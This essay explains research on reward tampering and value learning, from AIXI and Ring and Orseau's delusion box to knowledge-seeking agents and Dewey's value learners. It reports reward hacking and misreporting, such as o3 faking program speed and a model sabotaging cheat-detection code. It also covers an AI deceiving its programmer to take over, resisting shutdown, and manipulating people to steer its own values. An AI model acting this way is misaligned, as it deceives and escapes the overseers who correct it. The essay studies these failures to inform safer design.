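### Yudkowsky's acid test

In 2003, Yudkowsky used AIXI to argue against Ben Goertzel on a mailing list about artificial general intelligence. Goertzel was building a system called Novamente and expected to learn how to make an AI moral largely by raising a young one. Yudkowsky replied that programmers who lack a theory of AI morality cannot tell whether they need one, because the AI may seem to be learning well until it is too late. He called this a silent catastrophic failure.

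He gave the example of a programmer who believes that morality is enlightened self-interest and therefore builds a completely selfish AI. While the programmer can punish it, cooperation serves the AI's interests, so it cooperates, and this seems to confirm the programmer's theory. Later the AI works out that it would do better by turning the humans into computing material. By then it also understands deception, so it offers the programmer a plausible plan for a wealthy shared economy, asks for permission to experiment with protein synthesis, and uses the results to take over.

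A reward maximiser fits this story closely. Yudkowsky claimed that no pattern of rewards during AIXI's childhood could make it safe. He thought AIXI was an "acid test" of people's intuitions, for the same reason he later wanted to use it against Hibbard. If Goertzel's approach would fail on AIXI and Goertzel hadn't noticed, Yudkowsky wanted him to accept that he wasn't ready to build anything more intelligent than a human.

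Goertzel accepted that such a failure could happen but objected, reasonably, that he had seen no argument that gave even a rough probability for it. Yudkowsky answered that the outcome depended on the kinds of mistakes people tend to make, so nobody could prove it formally. AIXI shows how a bad goal can lead to good behaviour in training, but not how often real projects would produce such a goal.

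### Dewey's criticism of reinforcement learning

Dewey turned the worry into a general objection in 2011. *Learning What to Value* argues that reinforcement learning in the real world can only define agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward, and that this goal does not match human goals. People can arrange for the agent to receive reward when it does work they want done, but this arrangement is part of the environment and does not change the agent's goal. An agent that gets more reward by bypassing this arrangement is still doing what it was designed to do. Dewey instead proposed an agent that learns which utility function is right.

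As soon as a draft of Dewey's paper appeared online, Curt Welch objected to it in a newsgroup exchange with Tyler (Tyler and Welch, 2011). Welch agreed that reward maximisers would wirehead, but complained that Dewey's alternatives were reinforcement-learning machines too. He was right if "reward" means any number that a machine maximises, but then the word no longer distinguishes safe designs from dangerous ones.

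Whether an agent has a motive to tamper with its reward depends partly on which scoring process judges its plans. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a box that issues rewards for what is happening in the world. An agent that aims for a high output from the box has a motive to hack it. If the agent instead uses the current box to score the predicted results of each plan, the plan to hack the box gets a low score, because the current box does not reward being hacked. This removes one motive for tampering, but it does not stop the agent from manipulating people if the box relies on their opinions.

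In 2014 Dewey stated what he called the reward engineering principle: as reinforcement-learning systems become more general and more autonomous, designing rewards that produce the desired behaviour becomes both more important and more difficult. This is because an autonomous system does more before anyone checks its work, and a general system has more ways of earning reward than its designers can foresee. The principle covers badly specified rewards as well as tampering. It is more cautious than the 2011 argument because it describes a trend that engineers may be able to keep up with.

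Paul Christiano's essay *Reward engineering* borrowed Dewey's term for research that uses a learned substitute for an objective that is too hard to optimise directly. For example, one network can learn to produce realistic samples by trying to fool a second network, which learns to spot fakes. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggests that a second agent could search for cases that the learning system rates highly and a human would not. It warns that this checking agent must be more powerful, in a somewhat subtle sense, than the agent it checks. This condition is hard to meet if the agent being checked is the most capable system anyone has.

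### Turner's objection

The argument assumes an agent that maximises reward, as AIXI does by definition. Alex Turner argued in a 2022 essay, *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, that a trained neural network need not aim for reward, or even represent it. During training, an algorithm uses reward to adjust the network's weights, which strengthens whatever computation led to the reward.

If engineers reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin, it may come to care about binned rubbish. If it then learned about its reward button, it might well avoid pressing it, because the next update would turn it into a robot that presses buttons and ignores rubbish. In a 2026 talk about what reward corresponds to in people, de Font Reaulx separates the same two roles. Reward has to be simple enough to work as an innate signal for learning, but it is also supposed to be what an agent tries to achieve,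 and these demands conflict.

Turner's objection is strong against anyone who extends the argument about AIXI to trained networks without further justification, but it does not affect the argument about AIXI itself. It also leaves open what training will produce. When the behaviour that scores highest during training is not the behaviour that best accomplishes the task, a network that aims at the score will score higher than one that aims at the task, and the updates will favour it. Experiments are needed to find out how often this happens.

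### When the evidence cannot settle the goal

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, consider an agent that must work out its goal from what it observes. In their example, a box displays a number between 0 and 1 to report how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. Everything the agent has seen so far is equally consistent with its reward depending on the number on the box or on whatever number is in front of the camera.

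The agent can test this by holding up a sheet of paper with a 1 on it. The reward will jump to 1, because the camera really is what sends it, and the agent will learn that the box hypothesis is wrong. No experiment can give the opposite result. If people try to tell the agent that they meant the box, it receives their message as another observation and can again conclude that the message itself was the goal.

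The test is worth running even if the agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability of only 1%. If honest work earns 0.6 a step as before, the agent loses at most 0.6 by running the test, and its expected gain over the following 999 steps is 0.01 × 0.4 × 999, or about 4. If its operators would punish the test, the agent does better to wait until they can't.

The weakest assumption is that the agent does not begin with a very strong bias towards the box hypothesis. A designer who could build in that bias would avoid the problem. The universal prior guarantees neither the bias nor its absence, because a hypothesis's simplicity depends on the programming language. Cohen and colleagues also discuss approaches that don't assume an unrestricted long-term planner, such as imitating people and planning only a short way ahead, and raise concerns about each.

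In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter wrote that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement-learning agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival, a much darker conclusion than Hutter's early remark about drugs. Besides the camera argument, this conclusion requires that the agent can defeat any human resistance and that it values protecting its reward so much that it leaves nothing for anyone else.

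Hutter had already helped to design an agent without that motive. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) describe a variant of AIXI that works in a sealed room with a human operator and seeks reward only in the current episode, which ends if the door opens. They show that it eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor while consulting the mentor less and less. Under a further assumption, which they tested empirically, it also learns that nothing it does to the outside world can affect its reward, so it has nothing to gain from taking over the world. It can still gain by manipulating the operator.

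### Language models that cheat on their tests

For a long time the evidence was mostly video-game glitches. Language models have since allowed better tests, because they can read the code that scores them. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat on, then gave it access to a copy of the code that computed its reward. The model rewrote that code to raise its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%. This is wireheading in the strict sense, in a model whose training had encouraged milder forms of cheating.

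METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found much higher rates of cheating without any special training. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), it tested OpenAI's o3 model on two sets of automatically scored tasks and detected cheating in 8 of 1,087 attempts at general software tasks (0.7%) and 39 of 128 attempts at AI research tasks (30%). The rate was probably higher in the research tasks because the model could see the whole scoring function. In one case, o3 had to make a program faster and instead altered the timing so that the program looked fast. In another, it searched the running scoring program for the correct answer and returned that.

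These results support the second, third and fourth steps of the argument. The model treated its score as the output of a process, found a way to act on that process, and did so when that was easier than doing the task. The results are weaker evidence for the first step. METR was measuring o3, not training it, so the model got no reward for a high score. It may have been aiming at the score, or it may have kept a habit of making tests pass that had been rewarded in training, as Turner's account would predict.

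An experiment at Anthropic helps more with that question. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real coding tasks where the cheats worked. One trick was to end the program with a success code before any test could fail. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to passing tests. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases.

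The sabotage is relevant to the fifth step because a working detector would threaten a cheating model's future scores, but weakening one piece of code is much less extreme than disabling the people who wrote it. The researchers then repeated the training but told the model that cheating was acceptable. It still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%. If the model had simply become a reward maximiser, the new instructions should have made little difference, because the same cheats earned the same reward in both versions. The change fits better with Turner's view that reward strengthens whatever the network was doing when it earned the reward, including how it understood its own behaviour.

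## The delusion box and the knowledge-seeking agent

A designer could try to stop an agent from tampering with its reward signal by leaving the signal out. The agent could instead pursue a goal, predict what it will see, or seek knowledge. In a paper for a conference in Mountain View, California, in August 2011, Ring and Orseau compared these three kinds of agent with one that seeks reward, giving each the same chance to deceive itself. They concluded that the reward-seeking agent would take it, and so would the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents, even though those two receive no reward. Only the knowledge-seeking agent would not, and they suggested that it might be the best basis for artificial general intelligence.

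### How the box works

Ring and Orseau split the environment into two parts. The inner environment is the world in the ordinary sense. The delusion box stands between that world and the agent's senses, and runs any program the agent sends it. Each action is therefore a pair, a = ⟨d, aᵉ⟩. The inner environment receives aᵉ and returns an observation oᵉ. The box then applies the program d to oᵉ, and the agent receives the result:

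o = d(oᵉ)

At the start, d passes every observation through unchanged. Suppose a cleaning robot observes a camera image and a reward, and the inner environment returns an image of a dirty floor and a reward of 0.2. The robot can send a program that changes the reward to 1 and leaves the image alone, or one that replaces the image with a picture of a clean floor. The inner environment has no access to d, so what the robot chooses to see doesn't affect what happens there.

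Ring and Orseau intended the box as an abstraction of tampering, such as an agent reprogramming the hardware that issues its reward. They thought a real agent would probably find some such shortcut, because it would have a great deal of control over its immediate surroundings. Their box is an extreme case because it takes no effort to use and never breaks down. It is therefore a good test of what an agent is motivated to do, though it gives little indication of how often a real machine would succeed at tampering.

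### Four agents with the same chance to cheat

All four agents choose actions by the recursion that defines AIXI. They differ only in the utility function u and the horizon function w.

| Agent | Utility of a history | Weight on future steps |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner | The latest reward, between 0 and 1 | 1 for each of the next m steps, then 0 |
| Goal-seeker | 1 at the step when its observations meet the goal, otherwise 0 | Halves with each further step |
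| Prediction-seeker | 1 if it predicted the latest observation correctly, otherwise 0 | 1 for each of the next m steps, then 0 |
| Knowledge-seeker | −ρ(h) | 1 for the step exactly m steps ahead, otherwise 0 |

The goal-seeker can reach its goal only once, and because the weights halve at each step, it tries to do so as early as possible. The prediction-seeker always guesses the observation most probable under its prior. For the knowledge-seeker, ρ(h) is the total prior weight of the programs still consistent with the history, so the agent does best by ruling out as much of that weight as it can. Its utilities are negative, which breaks Ring and Orseau's rule that utilities lie between 0 and 1, but adding 1 to each would change no decision.

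Each agent also has an informed version, which already knows the true environment and uses that knowledge to plan. An informed knowledge-seeker makes sense even though it already knows the environment, because its utility is still −ρ(h), which measures how much an observer who started with the prior ρ would have learned by now.

### When the reinforcement learner uses the box

Let P be the probability the agent gives to having a delusion box, and let r̄ be the average reward per step it expects if it has a box and leaves it alone. Programming the box to show a reward of 1 is worth at least P per step, because that plan earns 1 if the box exists and cannot earn less than 0 if it doesn't. Leaving the box alone is worth at most P · r̄ + (1 − P), because the agent earns r̄ if the box exists and at best 1 if it doesn't. The agent will therefore use the box once

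P > P · r̄ + (1 − P), which rearranges to P > 1/(2 − r̄).

For r̄ = 0.5 the threshold is about 0.67, and for r̄ = 0.9 it is about 0.91. An agent that already earns good rewards has less to gain from the box, so it has to be surer that the box is there.

These figures assume the worst about trying the box and the best about not trying it. They show only the point by which the agent must have started trying it, and should not be treated as safety margins, because the agent may start much earlier. If there is no box, the extra program probably does nothing, and the agent earns r̄ either way. Trying the box is then worth P + (1 − P) · r̄, which is more than r̄ for any P above zero, so even an agent that thought a box very unlikely would try it.

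Ring and Orseau add that the Gödel machine would also use the delusion box. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at IDSIA, designed the Gödel machine as a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will increase its utility. This requirement would not prevent it from using the box, because doing so does increase utility as the program defines it.

The reinforcement learner needs to falsify only its reward. The cleaning robot can still see the dirty floor, and anyone approaching its off switch, while it collects a reward of 1 at every step. Ring and Orseau compare this with human drug use but note that the agent, unlike a human addict, can still reason and learn about the world. They also argue that, once the environment can damage its code, such an agent behaves much like one whose only goal is survival.

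### Agents without a reward signal

The goal-seeker's utility depends only on its observations. Let n be the smallest number of observations that would satisfy the goal, and let l be the number of steps it takes to reach the goal without the delusion box. Because the weights halve at each step, using the box to fake the observations is worth at least P · 2^−n, and reaching the goal without it is worth 2^−l. The agent will use the box once P > 2^(n − l).

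Suppose the cleaning robot's goal is to see one picture of a clean room, and the cleaning takes 11 steps. The robot will stop cleaning and look at a picture if it thinks the probability that it has a delusion box is above 2^−10, or about one in a thousand.

Much of this is due to the steep discount. If the weights fell by only 1% a step, the same calculation would give a threshold of 0.99^10, or about 0.90. But this bound assumes that the robot earns nothing after a failed attempt. If the robot loses just one step by trying the box and can then clean the room as before, the threshold with the gentler discount is about 0.09. A patient goal-seeker needs a higher chance of success than Ring and Orseau's, but it will still try the box well before it is certain that the box will work.

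The robot may know that the picture of a clean room is fake, but its utility function depends only on the picture. Hibbard later proposed fixing this by computing utility from the agent's model of the world.

Ring and Orseau analyze the prediction-seeker by counting its mistakes. Each wrong guess rules out at least half the remaining prior weight, so a predictor makes roughly −log₂ ρ(q) errors before it learns to predict an environment q with prior weight ρ(q). Suppose the true world, including its box, has a prior weight of 2^−1000, while all possible worlds with boxes have a combined weight of 2^−20. The agent could make around 1,000 errors before it learns to predict the true world, but only about 20 before it becomes confident that there is a box of some kind. It can then program the box to show only zeros, predict every one correctly, and never have to learn anything else about the world.

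The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have to overwrite their observations to benefit from the delusion box, so using it blinds them to the outside world. Ring and Orseau thought this was closer to what drugs do to people than the reward maximiser's use of the box. The blindness also makes these agents easier to deal with than a reward maximiser that can still see its operators approaching, unless they protect themselves from interference before using the box.

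### Why the knowledge-seeker leaves the box alone

In a simple case, four equally probable worlds each contain a delusion box and two lamps, and the combination of lamps that are on differs from world to world. The agent looks at the first lamp and rules out two worlds, then looks at the second and rules out one more. The weight of the worlds consistent with its history falls from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0.25. If it had instead set the box to show both lamps off, all four worlds would have been consistent with what it saw. The weight would have stayed at 1, and the agent's utility would have been −1 instead of −0.25.

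The program d is part of the agent's action, and the history includes every action, so every world with a box already predicts any observation the agent invents. Fake observations can at most help to show that some box exists, while real observations can also reduce the remaining weight towards that of the true world alone. For this reason, Ring and Orseau conclude in Statement 4 that the informed knowledge-seeker will not consistently use the box.

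The statement needs the word "consistently". A knowledge-seeker that doubts the box exists has a good reason to try it once, since the result is informative. It also has no objection to a program that swaps black and white in every image, because it can still work out the original. It avoids losing information, and no program can add information about the world to an observation.

In his interview with Muehlhauser, Orseau explained that an agent cannot add new knowledge to its environment, because it already knows what it would add. He thought knowledge-seeking might be the only non-trivial utility function an agent cannot satisfy by faking.

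### Where the arguments fall short of proof

Ring and Orseau were right to call these results "statements" and the reasoning behind them "arguments". The three agents that use the box must first believe in it strongly enough. A footnote assumes that the agent has already explored and that its estimate of P is "as high as needed". For the proof technique, the footnote cites a 2010 paper in which Orseau showed that AIXI does not always explore enough. An agent with an unlucky prior might settle into a routine and never find its box. The formula for the threshold is sound, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular agent will reach the threshold.

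The argument about prediction also has a gap. The error count applies to a predictor that keeps meeting observations it fails to predict, but the prediction-seeker chooses its actions and could avoid such observations. It might start staring at a blank wall before it has made the 20 errors that would reveal the box. An agent that stares at a wall is no more useful than one that stares at zeros, so the gap damages the proof more than the conclusion.

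Statement 4 covers only the informed knowledge-seeker, but Ring and Orseau conclude that the learning version will also avoid constant use of the box, because they expect each learning agent to end up behaving like its informed version. That expectation is false for AIXI, though Orseau proved something close to it for the knowledge-seeker.

### A theorem for curiosity

*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) described the agent as halfway between Solomonoff's method of prediction and AIXI. Solomonoff's predictor only observes, AIXI acts to get reward, and the knowledge-seeker acts to learn. Orseau proved that the knowledge-seeker is strongly asymptotically optimal for a class of horizon functions, meaning that the gap between its expected utility and the highest any agent could expect in its position shrinks to zero over time.

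The two levers that illustrated AIXI's recursion also show why curiosity helps. A reward maximiser that looks one step ahead never tries the right lever, which gives a reward with a probability of only 0.2. A knowledge-seeker learns nothing from pulling left, which leaves the remaining weight at 1. Pulling right leaves a weight of 0.8 with probability 0.8 and a weight of 0.2 with probability 0.2, an average of 0.68. The knowledge-seeker therefore pulls right immediately, even though it also looks only one step ahead.

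AIXI has to give up reward to explore, but the knowledge-seeking agent faces no such trade-off because an informative experiment is itself the reward. Orseau told Muehlhauser that "exploration is exploitation" for this agent.

The theorem is weaker than it seems because it compares the agent only with others in the same position. An agent that has fallen into a pit where there is nothing to see meets the standard trivially, since no other agent could learn anything there either. The proof also applies only to deterministic environments, in which the same actions always lead to the same observations.

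Another advantage for Orseau was that the knowledge-seeking agent needs no teacher. AIXI needs one to define its task through rewards, so he did not consider it fully autonomous. In the 2014 journal version, *Universal knowledge-seeking agents*, he argued that a definition of general intelligence that depends on a teacher may be incomplete. That is a reasonable objection to a definition of intelligence, but the teacher was also the only part of AIXI's design through which people could influence the agent's goals, which matters for safety.

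### The detuned television

In the same interview, Orseau said that his 2011 agent had a defect. It might mistake noise for information and watch a detuned television forever. He accepted that one could call this a form of self-delusion.

Suppose the television shows one of 1,024 equally probable patterns at each step, and a lamp behind a closed door is equally likely to be on or off. The agent plans 10 steps ahead. If it watches television for all 10 steps, it expects the remaining weight to fall to 2^−100 of its present value. If it spends one step looking behind the door, it expects the weight to fall only to 2^−91, so it watches television. At the next step it again plans 10 steps ahead and gets the same answer, so it never opens the door.

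The agent calculates correctly, but it wrongly assumes that the world contains no real randomness. It considers only deterministic worlds, and a deterministic program that produces static must have every pattern of that static built into it. Each new pattern rules out all but one in 1,024 of the programs the agent was considering. In a deterministic world, the static would contain a huge number of facts, and the agent would be right to read it.

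This weakens the claim that knowledge-seekers cannot deceive themselves. Faking observations teaches the agent nothing because the delusion box runs programs whose output the agent can work out in advance. If the box also contained a source of random bits, the 2011 agent would have the same motive to use it as to watch the television, and it would cut itself off from the world much as the prediction-seeker does. A real machine would not need a box, because it could point its camera at something random.

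This early agent has two versions, which differ in how they score an observation o that the agent expected with probability ξ(o). The Square agent's utility is −ξ(o), which cannot exceed 0. The Shannon agent's utility is −log ξ(o), which has no upper limit, so an observation with a probability of 2^−100 is worth 100 bits. Both agents prefer improbable observations, which static supplies endlessly.

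### Counting only what changes the agent's mind

Two years later, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) fixed the problem in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*. Their agent, KL-KSA, allows for randomness in the world and values an observation by how much it changes the agent's beliefs about which world it is in.

Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, show where surprise comes from by splitting the probability of an observation into two factors:

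ξ(o) = Σ w(ν) · ν(o)

Here ν is a possible world, w(ν) is the probability the agent gives to that world, and ν(o) is the probability of observation o in that world. An observation can be surprising because the agent doesn't know which world it is in, an uncertainty expressed by w. It can also be surprising because the world is random, in which case ν(o) is small even for the world the agent believes it is in. More observation can remove the uncertainty but not the randomness, and the 2011 agents valued both kinds of surprise.

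There are two ways to measure the change in belief. One is the fall in entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, where w is the agent's belief before the observation and w′ its belief afterwards:

gain = Ent(w) − Ent(w′), with Ent(w) = −Σ w(ν) · log₂ w(ν)

The other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the old beliefs to the new ones, which gives KL-KSA its name:

gain = Σ w′(ν) · log₂ (w′(ν) / w(ν))

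With either measure, the television no longer attracts the agent. Suppose the agent considers two random worlds equally probable, one with the lamp on and one with it off, and the television behaves the same way in both. Every pattern has a probability of 1/1,024 in each world, so seeing one leaves the agent's beliefs at 0.5 and 0.5, and the gain is zero. Looking behind the door changes them to 1 and 0, a gain of one bit, so the agent opens the door.

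The two measures can give opposite results for a single observation. An agent that is 90% sure of one world might see something that lowers its confidence to 50%. Its entropy rises from 0.47 to 1 bit, so it has lost about 0.53 bits by the first measure but gained about 0.74 bits by the second. The second seems a better description of finding out that you were overconfident. The difference doesn't affect what the agent does, because it plans by averages, and the two measures have the same average over all the observations it expects. The second measure has the advantage of remaining finite under the universal prior, whose entropy is infinite.

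*Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018), a comparison of formal motives for agents, credits Storck and colleagues with an earlier version of the information-gain motive in 1995. Orseau and his co-authors applied this motive to the class of all computable random environments and proved how the resulting agent behaves.

Orseau and colleagues showed that KL-KSA learns to predict the consequences even of actions it does not take, a guarantee AIXI lacks. KL-KSA has a reason to test any action whose consequences it can't predict, since the result would be informative. It still may not identify the true world, because no amount of evidence can rule out a world that behaves exactly like ours until next year and then changes.

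They also showed that KL-KSA avoids inescapable traps. In the kind of trap Orseau discussed with Muehlhauser, every observation is the same whatever the agent does. An agent that defined knowledge as the ability to predict its own future might enter one on purpose, because its predictions would then always be right. KL-KSA assigns no value to being there, because it would have nothing left to learn. However, it can avoid only the traps it has some reason to expect. In Hutter's heaven-and-hell worlds, it has no more warning than AIXI.

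### The agents in a maze

Aslanides and his co-authors ran small approximations of these agents in mazes, mostly on a 10-by-10 grid. The agent could observe only whether each of the four neighbouring tiles was a wall. One tile contained a dispenser that paid a reward with a probability of 0.75 at each step. In one set of runs, the agent was given the maze's layout and had to find the dispenser.

Once the Square and Shannon agents had found the dispenser, its irregular payments were the only unpredictable thing left in the maze, giving about 0.81 bits of surprise a step, so they stayed there. They were not seeking the reward, but an observer who judged them by their behaviour could easily have taken them for reward maximisers.

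KL-KSA had nothing more to learn after finding the dispenser, so all its actions were equally good and it wandered at random. It therefore explored slightly more of the maze than the other two agents. The difference was much larger when the agents did not know the layout and had to learn about each tile separately. In one run, KL-KSA found the dispenser after about 36 steps, ignored it, and had discovered more than 90% of the maze by step 440.

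These toy experiments use a planner that looks only six steps ahead, but they confirm that the repair works as the theory predicts. The random wandering also matters for safety, because a knowledge-seeker with nothing left to learn has no preferences and so would be no more inclined to look after the maze than to wreck it.

### Would a curious machine spare anyone?

Ring and Orseau favoured the knowledge-seeker as a basis for general AI because it is the only one of their four agents that behaves as its designers intended. The comparison is somewhat unfair. The cleaning robot's designers wanted a clean room, but their utility function expresses that goal only roughly, so the robot can satisfy the function and still disappoint them. The knowledge-seeker is supposedly built by people who want only what its utility function measures, but hardly anyone who builds an AI wants only that.

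Even people who wanted a machine for research would want it to learn about some things more than others. KL-KSA assigns the same utility to a cure for cancer as to a trivial fact that takes the same number of bits. It could also produce trivial facts on purpose. If it made bent coins and considered every possible bias equally likely, the first toss of each coin would give it about 0.28 bits of information about that coin. A factory making a million coins a day would give it about 280,000 bits a day from first tosses alone. The agent has not deluded itself, because this is real knowledge about the world, but it has found a source of utility that is useless to everyone else, which is the outcome the delusion box was supposed to warn against.

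The more serious objection is that curiosity gives the agent no reason to spare people. If it can learn 5 bits a day by watching the inhabitants of a valley, or 8 bits a day by clearing the valley and filling it with telescopes, it will clear the valley. It would leave the people alone if it could learn 9 bits a day from them, but that figure would probably fall as it got to know them. Its utility function also distinguishes between interviewing people and dissecting them only by how much the agent learns from each.

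The knowledge-seeking agent does, however, have some reason to preserve human beings. They are among the most complicated things it is likely to find, and destroying them would destroy a source of information that it might not be able to recreate. KL-KSA avoids traps because they would leave it nothing to learn, and a world without people would leave it somewhat less to learn. A pure reward maximiser that has secured its reward has no such reason to keep anyone alive. The knowledge-seeker might well keep people alive for longer, but only as objects of study, and a sufficiently detailed recording might serve just as well.

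A knowledge-seeking agent would also resist being switched off, for much the same reason as a reward maximiser would. An agent that no longer runs can't learn, so anyone who might switch it off threatens its future utility. Ring and Orseau showed that such an agent has no motive to falsify its observations, but their result doesn't remove its motive to prevent shutdown.

To make a knowledge-seeking agent useful, people will have to give it another goal besides curiosity, and the obvious candidate is reward. Suppose an agent's utility is its reward plus its information gain. The delusion box can change the reward without changing the rest of the observation, so the agent can set its reward permanently to 1 and still explore the real environment. It loses only the information about the world that the true reward would have provided. This agent would be just as deluded about its reward as Ring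 and Orseau's reinforcement learner, though it would know more about everything else.

Another way to combine them is to use curiosity only to explore. BayesExp, which Lattimore introduced in 2013, normally acts like AIXI but temporarily acts like KL-KSA whenever its expected information gain exceeds a threshold. The threshold falls towards zero over time, so the agent never stops exploring for good. Aslanides and colleagues report that this gives BayesExp a guarantee that AIXI lacks: averaged over time, the gap between its expected reward and the best possible expected reward shrinks to zero.

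In a world with a reliable delusion box, the best possible reward is 1 at every step. If acting without the box always yields noticeably less, an agent can approach that maximum only by spending nearly all its time using the box. Ring and Orseau had to assume that their reinforcement learner would explore enough to discover the box. BayesExp doesn't need this assumption, because its curiosity ensures that it explores enough.

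## Agents that learn what to value

In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey proposed an agent that starts out unsure of its goal and works it out from evidence. The agent seeks neither reward nor knowledge for its own sake. The design requires two changes to the formula for a reward maximiser.

### From rewards to values

Suppose an agent has seen the history h₀ and is considering an action a. It will keep acting until a fixed final step m, and h stands for any complete history up to that step. The reward maximiser gives the action this value:

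V(a) = Σₕ ρ(h | h₀a) · (r₁ + … + rₘ)

The first factor is the probability that h is what happens if the agent takes action a, allowing for its own later actions. The second is the total reward in h.

Dewey's observation-utility maximiser replaces the total reward with a utility function that its designers write by hand:

V(a) = Σₕ ρ(h | h₀a) · u(h)

Hibbard and Welch objected to a draft of the paper, saying that an observation-utility maximiser was no different from a reward maximiser. They argued that if designers set the final reward to u(h) and every earlier reward to 0, the two agents would behave identically. Dewey replied that rewards come from the environment, so designers can't guarantee their values just by defining them. An observation-utility maximiser calculates u itself, so it has no external source of reward to control.

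An observation-utility maximiser can still fake its observations, as Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking robot did when it looked at a picture of a clean room instead of cleaning. A careful designer could write a utility function u that gives a low score to any history in which the agent tampers with its senses, but would have to foresee every kind of tampering. The designer would also have to foresee everything else that people care about, because u has to be finished before the agent is switched on.

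The value learner starts with a collection of candidate utility functions and averages over them:

V(a) = Σₕ ρ(h | h₀a) · Σᵤ P(u | h) · u(h)

Here P(u | h) is the probability that u is the right utility function, given everything that happens in h. The inner sum is the expected utility of h, judged by everything the agent will have learned about its goal by the end of h.

A forum post, *Value learners & wireheading*, illustrates this with a drone that has to deliver a sandwich to a customer who may be at home or at work. One candidate utility function values delivery to the home and the other values delivery to the office. Suppose each has a probability of 0.5, delivery to the right place is worth 1 and to the wrong place 0, and finding out where the customer is subtracts 0.1. If the drone flies straight to the house, the history contains no evidence about where the customer is, so the plan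 is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. If it checks first, it will know which candidate is right and can satisfy it, so that plan is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, and the drone chooses it.

The drone checks first only because the formula uses P(u | h), the probabilities at the end of the history. If the formula used today's probabilities, P(u | h₀), either destination would be worth 0.5 whatever the drone found out. Checking first would be worth 0.4, so the drone would never do it.

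### What the designers still have to supply

In Dewey's proposal, designers can list many candidate utility functions, including some they think unlikely, and leave the agent to find the right one. They therefore don't need a complete utility function in advance, but they must specify what counts as evidence for a candidate, and the paper leaves that open.

*Value learners & wireheading* points out how little the mathematics has changed. The inner sum depends only on h, so it is itself a utility function over histories:

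ū(h) = Σᵤ P(u | h) · u(h)

A value learner is an observation-utility maximiser whose designers wrote its utility function in two parts, u and P(u | h). An error in P(u | h) will make the agent pursue the wrong goal just as efficiently as an error in u would.

The universal prior doesn't help an agent much in learning what to value. An agent can test a hypothesis about the world by checking its predictions against observations, but a utility function makes no predictions. "Sandwiches are good" and "sandwiches are bad" are equally consistent with every possible observation until the designers add some link between what is good and what happens, such as an assumption that people tend to choose what they value.

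Inverse reinforcement learning uses that link to infer a person's goals from their behaviour. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that the inference depends on modelling the person correctly, and that earlier work on this problem assumed that the way people choose stays fixed. Someone new to a town might eat at a bad café every day for a week because it is the only one they know. An observer who assumes that people always pick what they like best will conclude that the newcomer loves the café.

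Another question is what the agent should infer. Sotala argues in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* that nobody has a satisfactory definition of human values and that the standard concept of a preference isn't enough. He suggests defining values as the mental representations that encode the brain's value function, which is roughly its stored estimate of how good each situation is. This would give a value learner a definite target, though it would still have to identify those representations.

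### Steering the evidence

The main objection to value learning is that an agent able to influence its evidence may steer itself towards values that are easy to satisfy. Suppose the sandwich drone's customer has an office that is hard to reach, so that a correct delivery there is worth only 0.4, while a correct delivery to the house is still worth 1. Asking a question reduces utility by 0.1, so an honest question leads to an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.6. But the drone could instead ask, "Shall I bring it to the house as usual?", knowing that its distracted customer will say yes wherever they are. If its designers wrote a rule that any yes proves the customer is at home, the leading question is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The drone therefore asks the leading question, and half the time it delivers a sandwich to an empty house and counts it as a complete success.

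Dewey's formula also allows a better rule, in which P(u | h) takes account of the fact that this customer always says yes. The answer is then no evidence, and the leading question is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, so the drone asks honestly.

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, studied when an agent has a motive to manipulate the answers it learns its values from. He listed ways an agent could get the answers it wanted, such as questioning people when they are tired, bribing them, or taking over the communication channel and answering its own questions. His main example is an agent that is split evenly between valuing cake and valuing death. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask its programmers which is right before it acts. If it doesn't ask, it will cause the deaths, because it values both equally and can produce more deaths than cakes.

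| Case | Value of asking | Value of not asking |
|---|---|---|
| Either answer is equally likely, and the agent judges by its present values | 1 | 1.5 |
| Either answer is equally likely, and the agent judges by the values it will have | 2 | 1.5 |
| The agent knows the answer will be "cake" | 1 | 1.5 |

In the first case, the agent makes the mistake that would have stopped the drone from checking. Dewey's formula corrects this by basing the agent's judgment on the values it will have. Armstrong adds that Dewey's paper still fails to distinguish between worlds the agent can't tell apart.

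The third case is worse because the agent judges by its future values and still does not ask. It can predict what its programmers would say, but its rule changes its values only when they actually say it. If its options were instead to bake three cakes or cause one death, it would ask, and would give up some utility to make sure somebody said "cake".

A rational agent can't treat facts in this way. If it knows that tomorrow's evidence will convince it of something, it should be convinced today, so its expected future probability for any claim must equal its present one. Armstrong proposed the same rule for values and called it the conservation of expected ethics:

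E[P(u | a)] = P(u), for every utility function u and every action a

The agent can still learn under this rule. Asking may move its probability for cake from 0.5 to 0 or 1, but the two outcomes must be equally likely. The agent can't choose an action that it knows will push its values in a particular direction.

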